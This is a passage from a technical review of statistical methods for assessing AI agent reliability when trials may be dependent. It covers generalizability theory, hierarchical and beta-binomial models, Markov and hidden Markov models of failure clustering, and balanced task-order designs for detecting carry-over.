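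The ICC can also fall when an agent improves. Suppose an old agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 50% and its ICC is 1. A new agent always solves the same half and solves each of the others 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 90%, its task variance is 0.01 and its trial variance is 0.08, so its ICC is 0.11. The new agent is at least as good on every task, but the proposed rule would reject the improvement.

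A developer can therefore use a paired comparison with a suitable error bar, but not the ICC, to tell whether a gain in accuracy is real. A developer who also needs steady behaviour can look at the trial variance or pass^k.

The method also exaggerates how many trials the ICC needs. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the task variance from the spread of the tasks' average scores without subtracting the trial noise left in those averages. With T trials per task, this inflates the estimate by σ_trial² / T. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the published ICC falls from 0.43 with two trials to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. The unsubtracted noise alone would produce a similar fall, from about 0.48 to 0.35 and 0.30. They recommend at least 32 trials for complex reasoning because the ICC estimate settles there, but subtracting the noise would remove most of the fall.

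### Adding sessions as a source of error

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits measurement error into several sources. The evaluator first decides what the scores should distinguish, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls the object of measurement. Facets are the other conditions that may vary, such as prompts or graders. A G-study estimates how much variance comes from each facet, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be.

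*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) notes that facets in education can include testing occasions. An agent's performance may vary between sessions, just as a student's may vary from day to day.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which tasks an agent finds hard. The agent makes five trials at each task, all in one session, and each task has a session of its own. The results have three sources of variance:

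- differences between tasks, 0.10;
- differences between sessions of the same task, 0.03;
- differences between trials in the same session, 0.12.

An evaluator who ignores sessions will count their variance as part of the difference between tasks. The reliability coefficient for a task's average over five trials then appears to be

(0.10 + 0.03) / (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.12 / 5) = 0.84

But only the first 0.10 comes from the tasks, so the true coefficient is

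0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.12 / 5) = 0.65

If the evaluator ran the same tasks again in new sessions, the two sets of task averages would have an expected correlation of 0.65, not 0.84. Other designs would give these coefficients:

| Trials of each task | Total trials per task | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Five in one session | 5 | 0.65 |
| Fifty in one session | 50 | 0.76 |
| One in each of five sessions | 5 | 0.77 |
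| Five in each of ten sessions | 50 | 0.95 |

With one session per task, the coefficient can't exceed 0.77 (0.10 / 0.13), no matter how many trials the session contains. Five trials in separate sessions also give 0.77.

The evaluator can't correct the 0.84 with the data at hand. The trial variance, estimated from the scatter of trials within a session, is 0.12, and the variance of the task averages is 0.154. Subtracting 0.12 / 5 = 0.024 from 0.154 leaves 0.13 for tasks and sessions together. The result would be the same whether all of the 0.13 came from tasks or all of it came from sessions. Adding more tasks or trials would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't separate the two parts.

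Repeating the sessions solves this problem. If each task has two sessions of five trials, half the average squared difference between a task's two session averages estimates 0.03 + 0.12 / 5, or 0.054. Subtracting the trial noise of 0.024 leaves the session variance of 0.03. With only one trial per session, the evaluator can still estimate task variance correctly but can't separate session variance from trial noise.

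The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that trials within one session differ only by chance. If the agent learns from each trial, the fifth result differs systematically from the first.

Repeating sessions in a fixed order, as Froger and colleagues did, also hides some carry-over between tasks. If one task always makes the next harder, the analysis counts that effect as part of the second task's difficulty.

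### Ranking agents instead of tasks

The coefficients discussed so far describe how well an evaluation distinguishes one agent's easy tasks from its hard ones. To compare agents, the evaluator has to make the agent the object of measurement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this change for benchmarks scored by language models.

It also matters whether the evaluator wants a ranking or a score. If a busy server lowers every agent's result by 3 points, the ranking stays the same but every score is 3 points too low.

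*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability coefficients ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and harness, and from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves.

The results of Bjarnason and colleagues show that the choice of harness can change the gap between two models. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of issues and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% with a minimal harness called nano-agent. With R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview was trained on, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%.

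Testing more tasks can't average out this kind of difference. With h harnesses and an unlimited number of tasks, the coefficient for ranking models is

σ_model² / (σ_model² + σ_model×harness² / h)

where σ_model×harness² measures how much the differences between models change from one harness to another. If the two variances are equal and the evaluator uses two harnesses, the coefficient can't exceed 0.67. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75, if the goal is to rank models across many kinds of work.

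The high coefficients for complete agents have the same weakness as the 0.84 in the session example. Hardy and colleagues had few repeated trials of the same task, model and harness, and their statistical model has no term for the run or the session. If something about a run raised an agent's scores across the whole benchmark, the increase would be counted as part of the agent's ability and would inflate the coefficient. The small run-to-run shifts in the SWE-bench Verified experiment suggest that this inflation is modest when every trial starts after a reset, but it could be larger in continuing sessions.

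Reliability coefficients can also be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used 60,112 scored evaluations to measure how safely six models behave on four benchmarks. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The number of models limits the precision, because the variance between models has to be estimated from only six.

### Hierarchical models

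A hierarchical model estimates the success rate of each task or session together with how much those rates vary. Each estimate uses some information from the other tasks or sessions, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose session success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If an agent solves all three tasks in one session, the model might estimate that session's success rate at about 65%, since three successes are weak evidence that the rate is 100%.

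*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with 47% accuracy and 6,768 reasoning questions with 84% accuracy. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is about 65%, midway between the two scores. Both figures are valid, since the plain average describes a typical question in this collection and the hierarchical estimate gives coding and reasoning equal weight.

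Partial pooling is useful when trials are expensive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on an agentic benchmark. As the amount of data varied, hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as the cluster bootstrap's. But stable estimates are not necessarily accurate, because a model's assumptions can keep its estimates close to a wrong value. NIST found that hierarchical models estimate uncertainty more efficiently when they are well specified, but they require more assumptions.

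Luettgau and colleagues model pass-or-fail trials as independent once the terms in the model have set their success rates. An evaluator can add a term for sessions if the data record which session produced each result. With only one session per task, a Bayesian model will still produce separate variance estimates for tasks and sessions, but the split between them will come from its prior assumptions. Hardy and colleagues give a similar warning about combinations of language models and harnesses that their data do not connect.

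### Excess variation without a known cause

If an agent makes n independent trials at a task with success rate μ, the number of successes has variance nμ(1 − μ). A beta-binomial model allows more variation than this. It draws a success rate from a beta distribution for each group of trials, then draws the trials with that rate. The variance becomes

nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two trials in the group. The factor in square brackets has the same form as the design effect.

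In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), Buran and Čadek combine this idea with a Rasch model, which predicts each success rate from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. They fitted the combined model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and to Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. On both, the results varied much more than the ordinary binomial version allows. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

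The extra variation can arise even if trials do not influence one another. A Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent, so an agent that is unusually good at geometry, for example, will solve geometry problems more often than the model predicts in trial after trial. Such mismatches probably account for much of the extra variation, because it also appears on AIME, where each answer normally comes from a fresh conversation.

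The same doubt applies to *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models find known software vulnerabilities. A beta-binomial model predicted held-out results far better than a binomial one, and the paper concludes that repeated attempts are correlated. Correlated attempts could explain this result, but so could some models being better at finding certain vulnerabilities than a Rasch model predicts. Letting vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones did not improve the fit, which makes one kind of departure from the Rasch model less likely but does not rule out others.

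Two agents can produce the same distribution of success counts for different reasons. Suppose a statistical model predicts a 50% success rate for each task in a group, and an agent tries each task five times in a single session, with a separate session for each task. One agent has a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, in every session. The other finds all the tasks equally hard, but has a 90% chance on any task in a good session and a 10% chance in a bad one, with good and bad sessions equally likely. A beta-binomial model fits both sets of counts equally well. If the evaluator reruns the tasks in new sessions, the first agent will tend to solve the same tasks again, while the second agent's earlier results will not predict which tasks it solves.

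Counts also discard the order of the results. Five successes followed by five failures give the same count as ten alternating results, although the first pattern might mean that something changed halfway through. Researchers can look for such changes by fitting a hidden Markov model to the ordered results.

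## Models that infer a hidden state from the sequence of results

A hidden Markov model infers an unrecorded condition, such as whether a session is going well or badly, from a sequence of successes and failures. This condition sets the chance of success on each task and can change between tasks. Researchers who use hidden Markov models to assess the reliability of language models build on simpler models developed for software whose failures come in clusters.

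### Why ordinary software fails in clusters

A program can fail several times in a row even if it keeps nothing in memory. A control program for a boiler reads temperatures that change slowly, so if it mishandles one reading, it will probably mishandle the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) summarises two further causes that Strigini described in 1996. A failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely (carry-over), or the environment may become steadily more demanding (a common cause).

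Chen and Mills (1996), in *A binary Markov process model for random testing*, proposed replacing the binomial distribution with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance that a run fails depends on whether the previous run failed. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, worked out what such a chain implies. Write p for the chance that a success follows a success, and q for the chance that a failure follows a failure. The long-run failure rate f, the correlation ρ between neighbouring results, and the chance of n successes in a row are

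f = (1 − p) / (2 − p − q)

ρ = p + q − 1

P(n successes) = (1 − f) × p^(n − 1)

Suppose a program fails 1% of the time after a success. If runs are independent, it fails once in 100 runs on average. If instead it has a 50% chance of failing again after a failure, it fails once in 51 runs on average. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi conclude that assuming independence gives optimistic estimates when failures cluster.

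That conclusion holds when the evaluator knows the failure rate after a success, but evaluators usually measure the overall failure rate instead. If that rate is one failure in 51 runs, clustering raises the chance of 50 successes in a row from 37% to 60%, even though the average gap between failures stays the same.

The journal version, *Failure correlation in software reliability models* (2000), leaves open how to estimate the chain from real test results.

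### A good fit without carry-over

In *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009) fitted such chains to tests of real programs. They checked for independence by counting how often each pair of consecutive results occurred and comparing the counts with those expected by chance.

They ran 152 tests of Indent, a program that tidies C code, in the order its developers had chosen. A test failed 41% of the time after a failure and 13% of the time after a success. A statistical check clearly rejected independence, and a Markov chain in which each result depends only on the one before it fitted well. For the GCC compiler, with 2,424 tests, the chain had to include the previous three results.

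The researchers then ran the tests in 30 random orders. Every test gave the same result in every order, so nothing had carried over from one test to another. The failures clustered in the original order probably because the developers had put similar tests together. A Markov chain can therefore fit a sequence well even when no result has influenced another.

None of the chains they tried fitted the results from a version of a third program, Space, that had five known faults. The first 10,000 tests were random, and their results looked independent. Other researchers had added 3,555 tests to exercise particular parts of the code, and these produced long runs of failures.

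Accounting for dependence hardly changed the estimated failure rates. The estimate for Indent was 18.0% with the chain and 17.8% assuming independence, and the estimates for GCC were 6.4% and 6.5%. The chains were more useful for predicting the next result than for correcting the average failure rate.

### Confidence when independence is in doubt

An evaluator may think that tests are probably independent without being sure. In an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao include this doubt in the calculation. They use a two-state chain with a long-run failure rate x and a chance λ that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ = x. The chance that all n tests pass is

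(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 demands on average, and an evaluator runs 10,000 tests. The expected number of failures is ten in every row of this table:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance that all 10,000 tests pass |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

In the last row, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so 10,000 passes are no more informative than one.

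Salako and Zhao's method has four steps:

1. The evaluator states how likely various failure rates are before testing.
2. The evaluator states the chance that successive results are positively correlated, and the chance that they are negatively correlated.
3. The method considers every joint distribution of x and λ that fits these statements.
4. It reports the lowest confidence, after the tests, that the failure rate meets the target.

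Suppose the target is one failure in 10,000 demands. Before testing, the evaluator is 75% sure that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and sees a 5% chance of positive correlation. If every test passes, the lowest confidence that the system meets the target is:

| Tests passed | Assuming independence | Allowing a 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
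| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The confidence values in the last column rise and then fall sharply. After a million tests, a good system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands would probably have failed at least once, while a bad system with perfectly correlated failures would almost certainly still be passing. The bad system therefore becomes the better explanation of a perfect record. Salako and Zhao prove that the lowest confidence eventually falls to zero whenever the evaluator allows any chance of positive correlation and treats the failure rate as a continuous quantity above zero. Allowing for negative correlation makes almost no difference.

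The collapse does not happen if the system might have no faults. If the evaluator puts the probability of no faults at 70% and of positive correlation at 5%, confidence after many passes approaches 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05), or 93%. An isolated failure can also help, because if failures were perfectly correlated, the system would have kept failing. In their follow-up paper, Salako and Zhao find cases where a few failures among many successes leave the evaluator more confident than an unbroken run of successes, though each additional failure requires much more testing.

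These calculations suit reactor protection systems better than language-model agents, which fail too often for an evaluator to expect a perfect record. But Salako and Zhao's explanations for a suspicious record apply to agents too. The tests may be unusually easy, or the program that checks the answers may miss failures.

The method gives a worst case rather than an estimate of how strongly results depend on one another. It also assumes the correlation stays constant during testing, so it cannot describe a system that changes after an update.

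### Four ways to model a sequence

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, compare four models of dependent results:

| Model | What sets the chance of success on the next task |
|---|---|
| Logistic model of past outcomes | A weighted sum of recent successes and failures |
| Markov chain on outcomes | The last result, or the last few |
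| Change-point model | The current segment of the session, with a constant rate until the next break |
| Hidden Markov model | An unrecorded state that can change after each task |

They choose the hidden Markov model because they expect conditions in a conversation to persist and evolve, whereas a change-point model detects abrupt breaks. But the two are less distinct than this suggests, because a hidden Markov model with a few states also jumps from one success rate to another. A more useful difference is that a hidden Markov model allows a session to return to an earlier state.

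### The independent model it extends

The hidden Markov model builds on HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. HIP-LLM defines reliability as the chance that a model completes the next n tasks without failure. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as individual benchmarks. It uses partial pooling to share information between subdomains in the same domain.

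The evaluator also specifies an operational profile, meaning how often users bring each kind of task. So a model that is good at coding and poor at legal questions is more reliable for a programmer than for a lawyer.

HIP-LLM can use a range of prior assumptions instead of a single one. A simple version for one subdomain starts from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If a model solves 8 of 10 tasks, its estimated success rate is (8 + α) / (10 + α + β). If α and β can each be from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 64% to 79%.

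HIP-LLM assumes that results are independent once the success rates are fixed. It justifies this by requiring a new session for every task, and it states that agents with memory or shared tools need a different model.

### How the hidden Markov model works

The new model drops the requirement for a reset. It describes a session in four parts:

- The session is always in one of K states, and at the start each state is equally likely.
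- Each state s has its own success rate θ_s for each subdomain.
- After each task, the session moves from state s to state s′ with probability A(s, s′), which includes the chance of staying where it is.
- The next task's result depends only on its subdomain and the new state.

The evaluator sees the results and subdomains but not the states. A fitting program draws thousands of sets of success rates and transition probabilities that are plausible given the results. The spread of these draws gives the interval for the model's reliability.

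To find the chance of n successes in a row, the researchers work one task at a time. If R_s(n) is that chance when the next task takes place in state s, then for tasks from a single subdomain

R_s(1) = θ_s

R_s(n) = θ_s × sum over s′ of A(s, s′) × R_s′(n − 1)

To succeed at n tasks in a row, the session must succeed at the current task, move to some state, and succeed at the remaining n − 1 tasks from there. The overall chance of doing so is the average of R_s(n), weighted by the probability that the next task takes place in each state s. When a domain contains several subdomains, their success rates are first averaged within each state using the operational profile.

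Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time in a good state and 50% of the time in a bad one. After each task, it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state. Its chance of two successes in a row from the good state is 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50), or 0.86. Continuing in this way gives:

| Successes in a row | Start in good state | Start in bad state | Even start | Independent tasks with the same average |
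|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

If a session is equally likely to start in each hidden state, the chance of success on all five tasks is 0.33, compared with 0.20 for independent tasks. The average success rate is 72.5% in both cases, but the hidden state concentrates the failures in fewer sessions.

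A Markov chain on outcomes with the same average and the same correlation between neighbouring results would give 0.27. In that chain, the chance of success after a success is 78%, however many successes came before. In the hidden Markov model, the chance is also 78% after one success, but it rises to 86% after five in a row because a longer run is stronger evidence of the good state.

The hidden state also makes the average score less certain. Over a session of 400 tasks, the standard error would be 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if the results were independent.

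### One conversation for each domain

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on reasoning and coding. For reasoning, the models answered yes/no questions from BoolQ, then reading-comprehension questions from RACE-H. For coding, they worked on data science problems from DS-1000, then Python problems from MBPP. Each model did all the tasks in a domain in one conversation, which kept every earlier question and answer.

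To choose the number of states, the researchers fitted the model to the first 70% of each session and scored its predictions for the rest. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual results, so a score closer to zero is better:

| Session | One state | Three states | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.43 | −72.22 | +0.21 |
| Claude, coding | −21.54 | −23.05 | −1.51 |
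| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.20 | −70.38 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.63 | −25.36 | +0.27 |

With one state, the results are independent, as in HIP-LLM. The researchers chose one state for Claude's coding session and GPT-5.2's reasoning session, and three for the other two sessions. Four states scored very slightly better in those two sessions, but the researchers did not think the gain justified the extra computation.

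For Claude's reasoning tasks, the three states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The estimated chance of staying in the same state was between 94% and 98%, so a state would typically last 16 to 45 tasks. The model estimated Claude's chance of success on the next reasoning task at 0.893, with a 95% interval 0.218 wide, while HIP-LLM gave a much narrower interval. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that assuming independence may make reliability estimates overconfident.

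### Does the wide interval come from dependence?

The predictive gains are very small. A gain of 0.21 means that the three-state model gave Claude's later results a probability 1.24 times as high as the one-state model did. If the two models were considered equally likely beforehand, those results would raise the three-state model's probability of being right to 55%. For GPT-5.2's coding tasks, the figure would be 57%. Choosing the best of several scores in each of four sessions could easily produce gains this small by chance.

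Strong dependence should be easier to detect. If Claude's session moved among the three states as the fitted model describes, knowing the current state would improve predictions by about 0.24 log units per task on average. The model's total improvement over the entire test segment was smaller than that. We would expect some shortfall, because the model doesn't observe the state directly and the session may have stayed in one state during the test segment. Still, the result gives little support for three distinct, lasting states.

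A shuffle gives a more direct check. The researchers put Claude's recorded results in random order and fitted the model again:

| Order of Claude's reasoning results | Estimated success rate | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.893 | 0.218 |
| Fully shuffled | 0.889 | 0.228 |
| Shuffled in blocks | 0.895 | 0.205 |

A full shuffle removes any systematic link between neighbouring results, so the interval should have become much narrower if such links had made it wide. It became slightly wider, so dependence in the original order cannot explain most of the width. Differences this small could come from the particular shuffle, although Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that order matters.

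They also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true process:

| Simulated data | Model | Error in estimated success rate | Width of 95% interval | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Hidden Markov | 0.0006 | 0.162 | −716.7 |
| Dependent | HIP-LLM | 0.0075 | 0.024 | −737.7 |
| Independent | Hidden Markov | 0.0217 | 0.146 | −718.2 |
| Independent | HIP-LLM | 0.0080 | 0.026 | −717.9 |

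The simulation shows that the method can detect strong dependence. On dependent data, the hidden Markov model's log score was 21 units better than HIP-LLM's. Proportionally, that gain is about ten times the gain on Claude's reasoning tasks.

The interval widths are much less informative. The hidden Markov model's interval was 0.162 wide on dependent data and 0.146 wide, or about 90% of that, on independent data. HIP-LLM's interval on the independent data was only 0.026 wide. Most of the hidden Markov model's width probably comes from its extra parameters. A three-state model has to estimate the chances of moving between states as well as three success rates for every subdomain, and many combinations of these values fit the same results about equally well.

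The simulation also doesn't show that HIP-LLM is overconfident. On dependent data, its estimate was off by 0.0075, within its interval of about ±0.012. The hidden Markov model's error of 0.0006 may be partly luck, since its interval was about ±0.08.

Ignoring real dependence makes error bars too narrow, as the two-state example shows. The difference between these two models' log scores is a better guide to that dependence than the widths of their intervals, which cannot measure it. On the real sessions, the difference in log scores was close to zero.

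### What the starting state changes

The published transition probabilities imply a long-run success rate of about 0.69 for Claude's reasoning tasks, although the reported rate for the next task is 0.89. Both can follow from one model, because the chance of success on the next task depends on the state in which the session begins. These figures follow from the published success rates and transitions:

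| Starting point | Next task succeeds | Next five all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The previous task was in the 95% state | 93% | 70% |
| States in their long-run proportions | 69% | 40% |
| New session, each state equally likely | 59% | 29% |

For a continuing session, the model estimates the state at the last recorded task and then allows for one change of state. A rate of 0.89 would make sense if Claude's session had probably ended in the best state. However, the estimate was also about 0.89 after the shuffle, which suggests that Claude's success rate over the whole session was near 0.89. If so, the published transitions predict much worse long-run performance than Claude showed.

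Averaging may explain part of this mismatch. The published transitions are averages over thousands of fitted versions of the model, and a rate calculated from those averages need not equal the average of the rates calculated from each version. The fitting program could also use the label "state 1" for different conditions in different versions, so that the averages would mix those conditions together.

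The 59% for a new session depends on the assumption that all three states are equally likely at the start. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that the starting state matters less as a sequence gets longer. It is therefore a minor concern when fitting a long session, but it still affects the prediction for the first task of a new one. The data contain only one conversation, and so only one session start, for each model and domain. An evaluator who wants to predict performance in new sessions has to record many sessions.

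### What a hidden state may represent

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They warn that its results are not direct evidence that a long conversation changes a model's performance, because sessions built from benchmarks differ from real use. They also describe the states as statistical constructs rather than conditions inside the language model, and do not treat three as the true number.

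Even strong evidence for several states would not show that earlier tasks had affected later ones. A difficult passage in RACE-H, for example, can cause several failures in a row if its questions are next to each other. In GPT-5.2's coding session, the second and third tasks both involved finding connected regions in an image. The hidden Markov model has a success rate for each dataset and state but none for individual tasks, so it can fit a run of hard questions as a bad state. The clustered failures in Indent and GCC had much the same cause.

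Shuffling the recorded results cannot separate these explanations, because it removes the effect of grouping hard questions together as well as any effect of the conversation. To separate them, the evaluator has to reorder the tasks before the model does them.

The model also assumes that the chances of moving between states stay the same throughout a session, though an agent might become more likely to enter a bad state as its history grows. It further assumes that the next task doesn't depend on the current state, but a user who receives faulty code will often ask the agent to debug it. If debugging is harder than writing new code, failures will lead to harder tasks, and the model will overestimate the agent's reliability.

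Each domain has a separate hidden state, so the model cannot describe a session that alternates between coding and reasoning. The researchers average the two domains' results to estimate each language model's overall reliability. Assuming all tasks come from the same domain, the estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 0.13 for one language model and 0.15 for the other.

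## Designs and tests that separate carry-over from other causes

An evaluator who wants to know why failures cluster has to plan for it before the agent starts work. The first decision is whether to reset between tasks, and evaluators differ on this.

### Reset everything or keep the state

Anthropic advises running every trial in a clean environment so that the score reflects the agent and not what earlier trials left behind. In the same passage of its guide, it says that the agent under test should work roughly as it does in production. These two pieces of advice conflict when the agent keeps its files and conversation in production.

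Froger and colleagues argue for keeping an agent's state between tasks. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex solve one task after another while their history and files accumulate, and a reset deletes material they would otherwise reuse or misuse. Scores from isolated tasks can therefore hide differences that matter to users. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro are 0.6 points apart in isolation and 5.9 points apart in continuing sessions.

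The two sides measure different quantities:

R_fresh = average over tasks x of P(success on x | empty history)

R_t = average over tasks x and histories h of P(success on x | h)

where h is what t − 1 earlier tasks left behind. If both averages cover the same tasks, R_t − R_fresh is the average effect of carry-over at position t. Neither quantity is a corrected version of the other, so the choice depends on how people will use the agent.

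The two sides also partly agree, since both reset between the units they treat as independent. One side resets between trials, while Froger and colleagues start every session from a clean state because the sessions would not otherwise be independent.

### Why recorded results rarely settle the cause

Suppose an agent works through 20 tasks in one session and fails the 11th to the 15th. The evaluator may have put five hard tasks together, the server may have been slow for an hour, or the agent may have saved a faulty script during the tenth task. The score sheet is the same in all three cases. New runs would tell them apart:

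| Cause | The five tasks in fresh sessions, another day | Same order again, another day | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks placed together | Still fail | Fail again | Failures move with the five tasks |
| Slow server | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed |
| Faulty script from the tenth task | Succeed | Fail if the agent writes the script again | Failures follow the tenth task |

Economists face the same problem when they study unemployment. People without a job last year are more likely to have none this year, either because unemployment itself harms their prospects or because they would have struggled to find work in both years anyway. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* follows the economist James Heckman in calling the second case spurious state dependence. A statistical test can show that the order of results matters without showing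 why. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) notes that rejecting its model of stable differences between people does not by itself show whether the cause is an effect of past outcomes, correlated disturbances, or people changing over time.

Experiments can establish more, but they also need assumptions. Most methods for estimating a cause's effect assume no interference, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines as one unit's outcome not depending on the treatment of other units. Tasks in a continuing session violate this assumption. If any part of the history may matter, every history is a separate condition, and the 39 tasks before a fortieth can be ordered in about 2 × 10⁴⁶ ways. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) cites proofs that researchers can't estimate effects without some assumption about how units interfere. Each design below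 therefore assumes that only part of the history matters, or holds part of it fixed.

### The same tasks in fresh and continuing sessions

Running each task in both a continued session and a fresh one, as Froger and colleagues did in their paired experiment, cancels out differences in task difficulty. The difference between the two scores is the total effect of continuing the session, but it does not identify the mechanism. Froger and colleagues say they did not separate the effects of damaged data, lossy summaries, outdated beliefs and reduced effort.

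The comparison assumes that everything outside the session is the same in both conditions. If all the isolated trials run in one week and all the sessions in the next, an update to the model's servers will look like carry-over. *The Default Trap* (2026), which tests how agents plan with tools, avoids this by shuffling models, conditions and repeats into one schedule.

Researchers can also give every condition the same early history. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) includes an experiment that compares four memory arrangements on the same random sequence of tasks. The experimenters ran the first round once and replayed it to the other conditions, so luck in that round could not favour any of them. In later rounds, agents passed 82.3% of attempts with the paper's memory system and 70.5% without memory. Sharing the first round makes the comparison more precise, but a different first round could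 leave different memories, so the evaluator needs to repeat the experiment with several different first rounds.

### Random and balanced orders

Most memory experiments use a single task order because, as Dong and colleagues explain, each new order requires rerunning the whole sequence, including all the memory updates and retests. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) runs 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in one fixed order, four times per configuration. In 55 of 66 pairs chosen in advance, the order puts a task that could teach the agent something before a related task from another repository. This is sensible for testing whether memory can help, but a random order would probably give it fewer chances to help.

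Repeating one order does not show how much the order matters. The variance of a score has two parts:

variance = average variance between runs of one order + variance of the average score between orders

In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of task order and the variation between runs for programs that learn to predict traffic. They trained four algorithms on four tasks in all 24 orders, three times each. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in two common measures, and nearly all of that came from which task was first. After the first task, the effect of order was about as large as the variation between runs.

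Two of the orders differed only in their last two tasks but produced exactly opposite rankings of the four algorithms. Li and colleagues traced this reversal to chance variation on the first task, before the two orders diverged. These programs change their own parameters as they learn, so the percentages may not apply to language-model agents, but tests of those agents also need to repeat each order.

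*Speculate with Memory* (2026) uses records of earlier tasks to predict upcoming steps in an agent's run, and compares three task orders on six benchmarks. Without memory, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points between orders. Memory helped in every order. The best configuration with memory differed between orders on some benchmarks, though on WebArena the leading ones were less than 0.6 points apart.

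When there are only a few tasks, an evaluator can balance the orders instead of drawing them at random. In a Latin square, every task appears once in every position. This one has four tasks and four sessions:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Session 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Session 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Session 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each task also comes immediately after every other task exactly once. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, call a design like this balanced for first-order carry-over, meaning an effect that lasts one period. A Latin square with this property is a Williams design. With an odd number of tasks, the design needs a pair of squares, as in the drug trial *Symptomatic Treatment of Vascular Cognitive Impairment (STREAM-VCI)*.

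Suppose the agent's normal success rates are 80% on A, 60% on B, 70% on C and 50% on D, and that A leaves behind a file that lowers the next task's rate by 20 points. After many repetitions of the square, the evaluator would see:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | A 80% | B 40% | D 50% | C 70% |
| Session 2 | B 60% | C 70% | A 80% | D 30% |
| Session 3 | C 70% | D 50% | B 60% | A 80% |
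| Session 4 | D 50% | A 80% | C 50% | B 60% |

Tasks B, C and D average 40% immediately after A and 60% everywhere else, which recovers the 20-point effect. A simpler Latin square shifts the order by one place in each row: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. In this design, only B comes immediately after A, so B's average would be low and the evaluator could easily conclude that B is hard.

The balanced square assumes that carry-over lasts for one task. If A's file stays on disk all session, the evaluator should compare each task's results when A came earlier with its results when A came later, at similar positions. Forty tasks have 1,560 ordered pairs, and running each pair back to back once takes 40 sessions of 40 tasks. For long sessions, random orders are more practical, though they estimate an average effect rather than the effect of each pair.

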